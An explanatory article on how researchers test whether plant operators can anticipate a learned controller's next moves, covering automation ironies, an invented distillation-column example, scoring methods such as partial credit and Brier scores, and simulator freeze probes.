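# Testing whether operators can anticipate a learned controller's next moves

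## What does it mean to anticipate a learned controller, and why test it?

A learned controller is software that has learned through training how to run a plant, a vehicle or a robot, rather than following rules an engineer wrote. People still supervise it and may have to take back control, which researchers call a takeover. Researchers therefore test whether these people can predict what the controller will do next. In a forecasting task, a person looks at a situation, predicts what the controller will do, and then sees what it did. The forecast score measures how close the predictions were.

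### How a plant is supervised

A large chemical plant has hundreds of small automatic controllers. Each holds one quantity, such as a level or a temperature, at a target value (the setpoint), usually by moving one valve. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, by Ranjan and Kaisare, describes model predictive control (MPC), a layer that many plants add on top. MPC uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust many setpoints together. Operators monitor the controllers from a control room, are responsible for running the plant safely, and can switch off any controller whose actions look suspect. Alarms and interlocks (devices that stop equipment when a measurement crosses a fixed line) work separately from the controllers.

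A learned controller usually takes the place of MPC. It follows a policy, a rule learned in training that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which software receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail one such controller, which ran the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and set 12 values, including temperature targets and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy consumed. At each step the software drew about 100,000 candidate actions within fixed limits and discarded those that its neural networks predicted would push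 some measurement out of bounds. From the rest it normally took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. Occasionally it favoured uncertain actions instead, to learn from them. An operator trying to anticipate this controller had no written rule to look up, and the policy shifted a little each day because the networks were retrained on all the data so far.

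Training can also lead a controller to an operating point (the set of temperatures, flows, pressures and levels at which a plant is running) that the staff have never run by hand. The rule-based controller that Luo and colleagues wanted to improve on had kept many of its settings constant, so there was little historical data on the alternatives. The learned controller tried other settings and was rewarded for using less energy. In some situations it made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers used less, and the total fell. Overall, the two sites saved about 9% and 13% of their energy.

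Plants were moving towards their limits before learned controllers, though in the two cases below people chose the direction. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes a systems integrator who uses conventional advanced control to hold a process against several constraints at once. At a refinery described in the trade magazine PTQ (2025), predictions from a vendor's AI gave staff the confidence to move a product target closer to its specification limit.

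There are still few public examples of learned controllers in working plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the cooling work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. The longest-running industrial case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the controller was trained on a simulator, and then operators spent six months reviewing its advice and entering the settings they accepted. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Its supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced its formal adoption after almost a year on the column. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article, so the whole account comes from interested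 parties.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Concern about whether operators can take over from automation long predates learned controllers. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator is left to monitor the automation and step in when it fails.

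Taking over control requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may be inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than average.

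The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check automation that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Operators cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable.

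At the Yokkaichi column's old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators lost the practice of making about 3,360 adjustments over 35 days. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* counts this as a benefit because it frees operators for higher-value tasks, and also mentions that the results of manual trimming had depended on their expertise. If Bainbridge is right, that expertise is now declining. Her last irony also applies here: the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training people.

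Her paper argues from scattered studies and observations from plants and cockpits, not from an experiment, but it has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, with case studies from three domains, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to training, procedures and design.

One of Bainbridge's remedies was that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. A learned controller is not trained to meet this condition, because its reward covers only the result. A forecasting task tests how much the operator can still follow.

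### An invented example

Our example is an imaginary distillation column with made-up figures. The column is a tall vessel that splits a mixed feed into a lighter product at the top and a heavier one at the bottom. Steam boils the liquid at the base, and a condenser turns the rising vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid, called the reflux, runs back down the column. More steam and more reflux give a cleaner split but increase the energy bill. Flooding occurs when the vapour rises so fast that it holds the liquid up. The column then starts to fill, and the separation collapses.

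When the staff ran this column by hand, they kept it at about 80% of the flooding rate. Its learned controller resets reflux and steam every five minutes. When plenty of feed is waiting, the controller sometimes raises throughput and runs the column at about 94% of the flooding rate. Nobody on the shift has ever held the column that close to flooding by hand. If the controller finds no permitted action, it hands the column back to the operator.

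### Five meanings of "the next move"

Suppose it is 14:00 and somebody asks the operator what the controller will do next. The question could mean five different things.

| What the person forecasts | A possible answer for the invented column |
|---|---|
| The next action | At 14:05 reflux and steam will each go up by 2%. |
| The path over the next hour | Both will climb in steps until 14:40 and then hold. |
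| The resulting plant state | At 15:00 the products will be as pure as they are now, and the pressure difference across the column will be over a third higher. |
| The approach to a limit | The column will come within about 6% of flooding before 15:00. |
| The hand-back | If the feed changes sharply after 14:40, the controller will run out of permitted actions and return control. |

An hour contains twelve actions, and each depends on measurements that have not been taken yet. MPC calculates a future path, and in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues advise plants to show operators the predicted values. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built did not calculate such a path. Its networks predicted average energy use over a look-ahead period and the highest or lowest value that each measurement with a limit would reach in that period. The software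 then picked a single action.

To forecast the plant state, a person needs to understand the plant as well as the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) uses a distillation column that responds much more strongly to some combinations of inputs than to others. In a column that makes very pure products, raising reflux while cutting steam changes the products a great deal, whereas raising both hardly changes them. Raising both puts more vapour and liquid into the column, which brings it closer to flooding, but an operator who watches only purity would see almost nothing happen between 14:00 and 14:40.

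Limits themselves can be hard to follow. Luo and colleagues had to respect 24 limits on measurements. Some required looking one step ahead, and others several. One temperature limit varied because it was calculated from other measurements and from values the facility manager could change.

The hand-back is the rarest of the five events and matters most for takeover. In the cooling experiments, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, control went back to the existing rule-based software when no action was safe. On the invented column, it goes to a person. Advance signs may be faint because, as Bainbridge warned, automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. An operator could correctly predict the 14:05 action every day for a month and still not know when the controller will hand back control.

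### Predictable and legible behaviour

Research on robots supplies a further distinction, which concerns the direction in which the observer reasons. Anca Dragan developed it with Siddhartha Srinivasa, who chaired her thesis committee. Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Motion is legible if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently from the part already seen. Written as probabilities, the two inferences are:

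- Predictability: the observer knows the goal and asks which path is likely, P(path | goal).
- Legibility: the observer has seen part of a path and asks which goal is likely, P(goal | path so far).

By Bayes' rule, P(goal | path so far) is proportional to P(path so far | goal) × P(goal), where P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand.

To apply the rule to the column with made-up numbers, suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the controller is doing a routine purity correction and a 10% chance that it is starting a high-throughput run. Reflux goes up once, which is equally likely under both, so the odds don't change. Then reflux and steam rise together three times in a row, a pattern with a probability of 0.05 under a purity correction and 0.6 under a throughput run. The chance of a throughput run is now 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. Although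 the pattern is twelve times as likely under a throughput run, the operator is still close to undecided, because experience of routine days made a purity correction seem nine times as likely at the start.

The two properties can conflict. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but at first observers can't tell which object it is reaching for. When Dragan's software planned for legibility, the arm swung out to one side, which made the target clear sooner but the path less predictable. Studies of people working beside the robot suggested that legible motion led to slightly better collaboration than predictable motion, and that both worked better than motion planned only to reach the goal.

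This carries over to plants with one adjustment. A robot's goal changes from one reach to the next, while a plant controller's reward may stay the same for months. The controller's current trade-off does change, for instance from saving steam to gaining throughput, so that is the "goal" an operator would have to infer. Most forecasting tasks involve reasoning from goal to action, but an operator who walks up to a screen in the middle of an unusual run first has to infer the goal from the controller's actions.

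### Anticipating, trusting, liking and explaining

Anticipating a controller is different from trusting it, and a person can do either without the other. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokkaichi staff member recalls operators calling during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. In the same interview, the staff say it still sometimes makes moves that humans "would never think of", but they put its reliability at 100%. This is marketing material, but it describes people who trust a controller they cannot always anticipate.

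Forbes and colleagues describe the same split with MPC. Some operators switch it off whenever they don't understand an action, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others give it all the responsibility and blame it for every problem. An operator of the invented column who correctly predicts that the controller will run it at 94% of flooding may well trust the controller less as a result.

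Liking a controller is different from being able to anticipate it. Dragan's participants strongly preferred working with a legible robot and thought it more capable. She reported these opinions separately from how efficiently the team worked. Both rose together in her studies, but a questionnaire about comfort does not show that operators can predict a controller's next moves.

Explanations of a controller's move often come after it has happened. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine on which MPC controls two moisture readings with two steam pressures. After a disturbance, one steam pressure reaches its limit, and the controller lets the first reading drift off target so that the second can come closer to its own. They write that many operators would take this for an overreaction. An operator who has had the move explained can give the reason for it but may still fail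 to anticipate the next case. Displays can make this worse. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) reports that the usual screens, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support operators in monitoring or diagnosing MPC.

An operator can also forecast a controller's moves correctly without understanding the reasons for them. One who has merely noticed that steam goes up every afternoon might earn the same forecast score as a colleague who understands how close the column can run to flooding. The difference between them would show when the feed changes and the controller hands the column back. The central question is therefore whether a high forecast score predicts a safe takeover or shows only familiarity with routine behaviour.

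Plant researchers have begun to build tools for studying how operators work with automated controllers and advice. Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed simulates two reactors and a separator under model predictive control and logs the operator's every keystroke and mouse movement. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares people in a simulated formaldehyde control room with and without advice from a learned system. These studies concern confidence in a controller and the use of its advice, which are related to anticipating its moves but distinct from it. Most of the evidence on forecasting a controller's moves and taking over from it comes from outside plants, from games, robots, cars and simulators.

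## How are people asked to forecast an agent's next move, and how are the answers scored?

A forecast score depends on how researchers ask the question and mark the answers. Most of the methods come from studies of games and robots, where researchers call the acting software an agent. Many of those studies were designed to test explanations, and used forecasting to check whether an explanation had taught people anything about the agent.

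### Ways of asking

In the simplest format, people choose from a list of possible actions. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, trained software to play a reduced version of StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. They had 120 people watch eight ten-second clips and, after each one, pick the agent's next action from a short list that included "I don't know". In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 81 people watched an agent travel to a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down.

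Researchers can also ask people to forecast an agent's next action, read an explanation and then forecast the same action again, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). This shows how much each person improves, though some may improve only because they have had longer to think.

Picking the right action from a list is easy if the wrong answers are implausible, so some researchers let people name any action. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) showed people a board with 36 squares and had them enter the column and row of the square they thought the agent would take next (*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*). Gyevnar and Towers (2025) suggest letting people perform the predicted action themselves in an interactive copy of the game (*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

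Next-action questions are easy to score, because the researcher only has to run the policy and compare. Gyevnar and Towers warn that they reveal little about longer stretches of behaviour, since an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. The controller of the invented distillation column takes 288 a day. Researchers can instead ask for the agent's sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to achieve over the next handful of actions. On the column, people might be asked whether the controller is correcting purity or starting a high-throughput run. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so somebody has to label the situations by hand.

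People can also forecast a later state instead of an action. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) gave eight experienced strategy-game players multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. In plan completion, people see the first steps and supply all the rest. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a robot that had to visit five or six targets. They stopped it after zero, one or two targets, and people clicked the remaining ones in the order they expected.

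For a quantity that changes continuously, an operator could pick its path over the next hour from several curves or draw it on a trend display. Picking is easier to score, but the test designer has to supply the false curves. A good false curve is the path the staff would have followed by hand, because an operator who picks it has predicted what the staff would do instead of what the controller will do.

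In every format, people may confuse their own judgement with the system's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether people could forecast a language model's answers. It instructed participants to predict the model's answer rather than give the one they believed correct.

That study also asked "what would it do if" questions, pairing each of 50 items with seven altered versions. On the column, such a question would be "What would the controller do now if the feed were ten degrees colder?" The test designer can find the answer by giving the altered measurements to a copy of the policy, without touching the plant, but needs a simulator to find out how the plant would then respond.

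Gyevnar and Towers describe the reverse question of what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In their example game, a soldier protects a villager from skeletons, and moving the villager three tiles changes what the soldier does. Finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing. The question is still attractive for a plant, because one version of it is "What would have to change for the controller to hand back control?"

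People can also say how sure they are of any of these answers. Koujalgi and colleagues mention an image-recognition experiment by Bondi and others in which people answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not present" to "definitely present". An operator could give a percentage instead, which allows more exact scoring.

### Right or wrong, and the level of guessing

The usual score is the share of forecasts that are right. It means little without the chance level, the share that guessing would get right. If all the options are equally likely, chance is one divided by their number, which gives 50% for up or down, 25% for four actions, and just under 3% for 36 squares. A score of 60% is close to chance for up or down but very good for 36 squares.

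One common correction for chance is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.59 with 36. The correction fails if the agent does one thing most of the time, because a person who always names that action will beat the assumed chance level. A later section addresses this with a persistence baseline, which predicts that the next move will resemble the last. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, partly to see whether its answers are close to random or lean towards one option.

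Madumal and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct forecast, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. A person who answered "I don't know" to all eight questions would therefore earn 8 of the 16 points, close to the 8.53 average of the group without explanations. Because of this problem, they scored the answers again with 0 for "I don't know". The averages hardly changed, and the size of the change implies that only about six of the 960 answers were "I don't know".

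Under the second scoring method, the group without explanations got about 53% of its forecasts right. How far this beats guessing depends on whether the three choices in each question included "I don't know", which the paper leaves unclear. Chance is 33% if all three choices were actions, but 50% if only two were, in which case the group learned almost nothing from watching.

Guessing is harder to rule out when there are few questions. Someone guessing on four questions with two options each has a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, players who could see a diagram of causes and effects in the current situation answered 8 of 8 questions correctly. Players in the comparison condition, who had no diagram but could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature of the game mattered, answered 4 of 8 correctly. The researchers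 say they had too few participants for a statistical comparison.

Questions can also be too hard or too easy. A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone succeeds. In both cases, researchers cannot use the scores to distinguish people or groups, and may wrongly conclude that there is no difference between them. Koujalgi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching traffic cones. "Will it hit any cones?" has two possible answers, while "Which cone will it hit, if any?" has many, and exactly correct answers become rarer as the number of options grows. As an extreme case, they cite a version of StarCraft with about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step.

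### A board game with 36 squares

Koujalgi and colleagues encountered both effects in their experiment. They recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of them computer science students. The game was a larger version of noughts and crosses, played on a nine-by-four board, in which a player wins by getting four in a row. For every square, the agent's neural network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. The agent favoured squares with a high value, defined as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

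Koujalgi and colleagues tested three displays meant to explain the agent's choices. One showed the value of each square over time, another showed the values on a map of the board, and the third sorted them from best to worst. The eight possible combinations, from no displays to all three, were each given to about eleven people. Participants watched the agent play, then forecast four of its moves and learned the real move after each forecast.

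Of the 86 people, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth, which won the game for the agent. One caption gives the fourth-move figure as 89.5%, which would be 77 people. Random picks among 36 squares would produce two or three correct answers per move, so by this measure people did no better than guessing on the second and third moves.

But people were not guessing on the middle moves. On the second, 61.6% of them named the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its four best. Right-or-wrong scoring gave them zero, the same as for naming the worst square on the board. Under this scoring, there was also no statistically significant difference among the eight conditions, meaning that any differences could plausibly be due to chance.

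### Partial credit for near misses

The remedy that Koujalgi and colleagues propose is to measure how wrong a forecast is by the agent's own valuation of the actions. Two of their measures are simple subtractions:

- Loss in value = value of the action the agent took − value of the action the person forecast.
- Loss in rank = the difference between the ranks of those two actions, where rank 1 is the agent's favourite.

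As printed, the rank formula gives negative numbers because the agent's favourite move has the lowest rank. The paper's worked values are positive, so the formula should use the absolute difference.

They also applied the measures to data from Four Towers, an earlier experiment described in a later section. At one decision, the agent expected 31, −28, −284 and −313 points from its four possible actions, and took the one worth 31.

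| Action the person forecast | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 31 (the agent's choice) | 31 − 31 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Worth −28 | 31 − (−28) = 59 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Worth −284 | 31 − (−284) = 315 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Worth −313 | 31 − (−313) = 344 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Loss in rank goes up by one at each step, however much the values differ. The step from −28 to −284 is a drop of 256 points, and the last step is a drop of only 29. A person who forecast the action worth −28 made a fairly small mistake, and the people who forecast either of the two worse actions made large mistakes of about the same size. Loss in rank doesn't show this, but it works where people can't interpret the values, and it keeps a few huge values from dominating an average.

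The third measure converts ranks into letter grades. On the 36-square board, a forecast among the agent's four best squares earned an A, the next four a B, and so on down to an F for anything below about sixteenth place. The grades are easy to read and plot, but less detailed than the ranks.

Modified rank-biased overlap, the fourth measure, scores a group. It compares two ranked lists: the agent's actions from best to worst, and the actions the group forecast, from most votes to fewest. For each depth d, take the top d entries of both lists and count the ones they share. Divide the count by d, or by the length of the shorter list if that is smaller, and call the result A(d). The score is then

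(1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + … + pᵏ⁻¹·A(k)] + pᵏ·A(k)

where k is the length of the longer list and p is a number between 0 and 1. A lower p puts more weight on the top of the lists. Suppose most of a group names the agent's best square and the rest name its third best. Then A(1) is 1, A(2) is one half, and every later A is 1. With p = 0.9 the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.955, which is the value that Koujalgi and colleagues report for a group that voted in this way on the winning move.

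They modified the measure because the original gave odd results. The original always divides by d, even after the shorter list has run out, so a group that voted unanimously for the right square scored only 0.57, while the group that split its vote scored 0.65. After the change, the unanimous group scores 1. The modified version is lenient. By the printed formula, a group scores 0.9 if every member wrongly names the agent's second choice. It also does not measure how well any single operator predicts unless each person ranks several actions.

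In the board-game experiment, the groups differed significantly only when answers were given partial credit. On the first move, loss in rank differed among the eight conditions (p = 0.042). People who saw the board map together with the sorted values were 15.4 places off on average, while the other groups averaged between 5.1 and 10.6. Without that group, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.68). With four moves and more than one measure, a single result just under the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence. In the Four Towers data, the groups did not differ significantly under either scoring method.

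Koujalgi and colleagues write that it is "unclear at this time" whether their techniques are good enough. Partial credit can remove a floor effect that exists only because the scoring treats every miss alike, but not one that exists because most people make the same forecast. In their view, it also shouldn't remove the ceiling effect for a move that plainly wins the game.

Partial credit is hard to give at a plant for two reasons. First, it requires a value for every action a person might forecast. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built predicted the energy use of each candidate action it kept, so an engineer could measure a forecast's error in energy. If a policy outputs a single action and no values, forecasts can only be marked right or wrong or compared with the chosen settings. Second, an action's value may not reflect its danger. Two actions on the invented column might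 use nearly the same energy while one takes the column much closer to flooding, and a forecast that confused them would lose almost no credit.

Koujalgi and colleagues left response time out of their score because it would penalise people who study all the information before they answer. Gyevnar and Towers call response time easy to measure but very noisy. A plant test should probably still record it, since a forecast that takes six minutes comes too late for a controller that acts every five minutes.

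### Completing a robot's plan

Fisac and colleagues had people predict a whole sequence of moves in their plan-completion test, which creates a different scoring problem. They recruited 242 people online and kept the 200 who passed attention checks. On each trial, a person saw a square field with five or six targets, all of which the robot had to visit. The robot paused after visiting none, one or two of them, and the person clicked the rest in the order they expected it to follow. An animation then showed what the robot actually did. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, whereas the board-game study paid everyone the same.

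Fisac and colleagues scored the answers by error rate and edit distance. The error rate counts a forecast as wrong unless the whole remaining order is right. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the forecast into the real sequence. Suppose the robot goes 2-3-4-5 and a person forecasts 3-4-5-2. Every position is wrong, but moving target 2 to the front corrects it with one deletion and one insertion, so the edit distance is 2. The reversed order, 5-4-3-2, has a distance of 4. The two scores showed similar patterns, and the researchers ran their statistics on the edit distance because it was the finer measure.

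In this format, the chance of guessing correctly depends heavily on how many steps the person has already seen. With five targets, there are 120 possible orders if the person has seen no steps, 24 after one step and 6 after two. Scores after two steps may therefore be higher only because fewer possible orders remain.

The robots followed planning software rather than a learned policy, which let the researchers control how easy each one was to forecast. One took the shortest route. Another took a route whose first target made the rest as easy as possible to predict, and a third did the same with its first two targets. People's forecasts were generally most accurate when the number of steps they saw matched the number the planner had assumed. A forecast score therefore depends on both the person and the controller, so an operator's score on one controller may not hold for another, or for the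 same controller after retraining.

Fisac and colleagues also estimated in advance how hard each item would be. They assumed that people expect shorter routes, though not with certainty, and modeled the probability of an order as proportional to e^(−β × length), where β sets how strongly people expect efficiency. With β = 1 and two possible orders, of length 10 and 11, the shorter one gets a probability of 73%, which rises to 95% if the lengths are 10 and 13. The model's probabilities correlated with people's accuracy at 0.87. Designers of an operator test could use a similar model to leave out items that nearly everybody would pass or fail, but they would first have to find out what operators expect of a controller, which is harder than assuming a preference for short routes.

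In a follow-up with 14 people, a robot drove to five targets in turn, and each participant steered a smaller robot to jam the sensors at the last three before the first robot arrived. Participants didn't have to state a forecast, because the order in which they drove to the sensors showed what they expected. They completed the task more often with the robot whose first target revealed the rest than with the one that took the shortest route.

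### Scoring a valve position

A valve can stand at any position between closed and open, so there is no complete list of actions to choose from. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a subset. The alternative is to ask for a number and accept it if it falls within a tolerance:

correct if |forecast − actual| ≤ tolerance

Suppose the column's controller raises reflux by 2.0% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points. A forecast of 1.6% counts as right and one of 2.7% as wrong. The tolerance affects how hard the test is. If the controller rarely moves reflux by more than 0.5%, "no change" is nearly always right and almost anyone can score well (a ceiling effect). If the tolerance is smaller than the measurement noise, even good forecasters will score poorly (a floor effect). One sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change what an operator does, which may be smaller at 94% of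 the flooding rate than at 80%.

When a controller has many outputs, even a skilled operator can score low if a forecast counts only when every output is right. The cooling controller set 12 values at once. An operator with an independent 90% chance of forecasting each value within its tolerance would get all 12 right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). It is better to score the outputs separately, or to test only the few that matter for safety.

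When operators forecast a path, the test designer can check it at each control step, but different scores can rank the operators differently. Suppose reflux starts at 100 units and the controller adds 2 units every five minutes from 14:05 to 14:40, then holds it at 116 until 15:00. Operator A draws this path ten minutes late. Operator B draws a flat line at 116 for the whole hour. With a tolerance of 1 unit, A is right at 3 of the 12 steps and B at 5, but A's average error is 2.7 units and B's is 4.7.

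Whether A or B did better depends on what the forecast is for. A correctly predicted how the reflux would change, which is more useful for judging whether there is time to intervene than B's correct prediction of where it would end up. The results of a test for that purpose should therefore include the average error, and perhaps the error in timing, alongside the share of forecasts within tolerance.

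### Scoring confidence

If people give a probability with their forecast, the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, can mark it. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. An operator who gives a 90% chance that reflux will rise scores 0.01 if it rises and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

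Suppose reflux rises on 8 of 10 occasions, and three operators all forecast a rise each time. Right-or-wrong marking gives each of them 80%. The Brier score separates them:

- The operator who says 100% every time scores (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.20.
- The one who says 80% scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.
- The one who says 60% scores (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.20.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and operators do best when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In general, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

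This is useful when the controller is partly random. The cooling controller sometimes chose an uncertain action to learn from it, and nobody could have forecast every such choice. If a controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, the best possible accuracy is 50%, and the best forecast gives each action a 50% chance. Koujalgi and colleagues think adding people's certainty to partial credit would be valuable, but leave this to future work.

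When an event is rare, a Brier score close to zero is not enough to show skill. Suppose the column's controller hands back control in one hour out of 100. An operator who always puts the chance at 0% never anticipates a hand-back, but gets a Brier score of 0.01. Another operator, who says 60% before the one hand-back and 5% in all the other hours, scores about 0.004. Either score, reported alone, would suggest a skilled forecaster. The designer has to compare each score with the 0.0099 that somebody would get by always stating the long-run frequency, here 1%. The operator who never expects a hand-back does slightly worse than that.

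## How is anticipation tested in simulators and in safety approval?

In the studies described so far, people had little to do besides forecast an agent's moves. Operators have to forecast while they run a plant, answer calls and deal with alarms, so researchers who work with pilots, air traffic controllers and plant crews test anticipation during simulator sessions. They usually treat it as one part of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

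### Pausing the simulator

A freeze probe is a question that people answer while the simulator stands still and its screens are blank. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley devised. It runs in five steps:

1. The researchers list what an operator needs to know to do the job, and write questions about each item.
2. The operators run the simulated plant as usual until, at a random moment, the simulator stops and every screen goes blank.
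3. The operators answer a batch of questions from memory, without talking to each other.
4. The simulator starts again from the same point, and may stop again later.
5. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's log.

Random timing keeps people from preparing for the questions, and blank screens keep them from looking up the answers. Asking during the session also avoids the faults of later interviews, which the reference entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* lists as forgetting, reconstructing events and over-generalising.

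Suppose the simulator of the invented distillation column freezes at 14:17, during a high-throughput run. The questions might include these:

| Part of situation awareness | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How close is the column to flooding? | 85% of the flooding rate |
| Understanding | Is the controller correcting purity or raising throughput? | Raising throughput |
| Projection | How close to flooding will the column be at 14:40? | 94% of the flooding rate |

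Researchers can take the correct answer to the perception question from the log, but an expert has to supply the one for understanding. Projection is harder to mark because the operator may step in after the restart and change what would have happened. Researchers can avoid this by copying the simulator's state at the freeze and running the copy without intervention.

Projection questions usually concern the plant rather than the automation. The Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, adapted the freeze probe for control rooms as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory. It asks operators how a temperature or pressure has developed recently and how it will develop over the next few minutes. An operator can often answer by extending the trend, for example by predicting at 14:17 that the column will be closer to flooding in ten minutes. Predicting that the controller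 will stop raising steam at 14:40 requires some knowledge of its policy. Someone testing a learned controller would have to write questions about the controller's actions specially.

Random freezes also tend to miss rare events. If the column's controller hands back control in one hour out of 100, a freeze at a random moment has a 1% chance of falling in such an hour. The test designer can avoid this by writing a scenario that leads to a hand-back and freezing the simulation at random moments within it.

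One objection to SAGAT is that stopping a task disrupts it. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reports two studies that found no disruption and no distortion from the limits of memory. She was testing her own technique, so researchers who use it should still run some sessions without freezes and compare performance.

The objection about memory is harder to dismiss. When researchers froze a simulation for experienced air traffic controllers, the share of aircraft that the controllers could report fell as traffic grew. They may have lost track of some aircraft, or they may have relied on the screen for details they could check at any time. An operator who can find the column's pressure difference in two seconds has little reason to memorise it. Defenders of the method can reply that people who have never taken in a reading won't notice when it starts to change.

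Operators may also start memorising readings once they have seen the questions. Drawing different questions from a large pool at each freeze makes memorising less useful.

### Asking while the work goes on

The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when they have time, and answers it. Researchers use the delay before the operator accepts as a rough measure of workload and the time from question to answer as the measure of awareness.

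SPAM measures how quickly operators answer, so it gives them credit for knowing where to look. Suppose two operators correctly answer a question about how close the column is to flooding. One takes 2 seconds because she already knew, and the other takes 15 seconds because he has to search three screens. A freeze probe might mark both right or both wrong, depending on what they remembered.

Critics say that the questions add to the operator's work and can change what they are meant to measure. A question about flooding prompts the operator to check the flooding display, where they may notice a problem they would otherwise have missed. Operators can also give up accuracy to answer faster, so a short answer time means little if the answer is wrong. The most serious problem is that busy operators put off questions or ignore them, which leaves gaps in the data when awareness matters most.

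Supporters can reply that the signal lets operators choose when to answer, and that control rooms are full of interruptions anyway. Test designers can make the questions sound like ordinary calls from a colleague. They can also treat ignored questions as results and report how often they occurred. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed a similar on-line query technique for air traffic controllers and paired it with a questionnaire.

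For a learned controller, the choice between freezing the simulator and asking questions in real time depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. A freeze leaves time for several questions about the next hour and lets the researcher copy the simulator's state. Real-time questions allow fewer forecasts, but researchers can also use them at a working plant, which can't be frozen.

### Measuring anticipation without questions

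Researchers can also infer anticipation from what people do. An eye tracker records whether an operator looks at the column's pressure difference before the controller raises steam or only afterwards. Someone who regularly looks beforehand may be expecting the move. The measure is indirect, since people can look at a reading out of habit or without taking it in.

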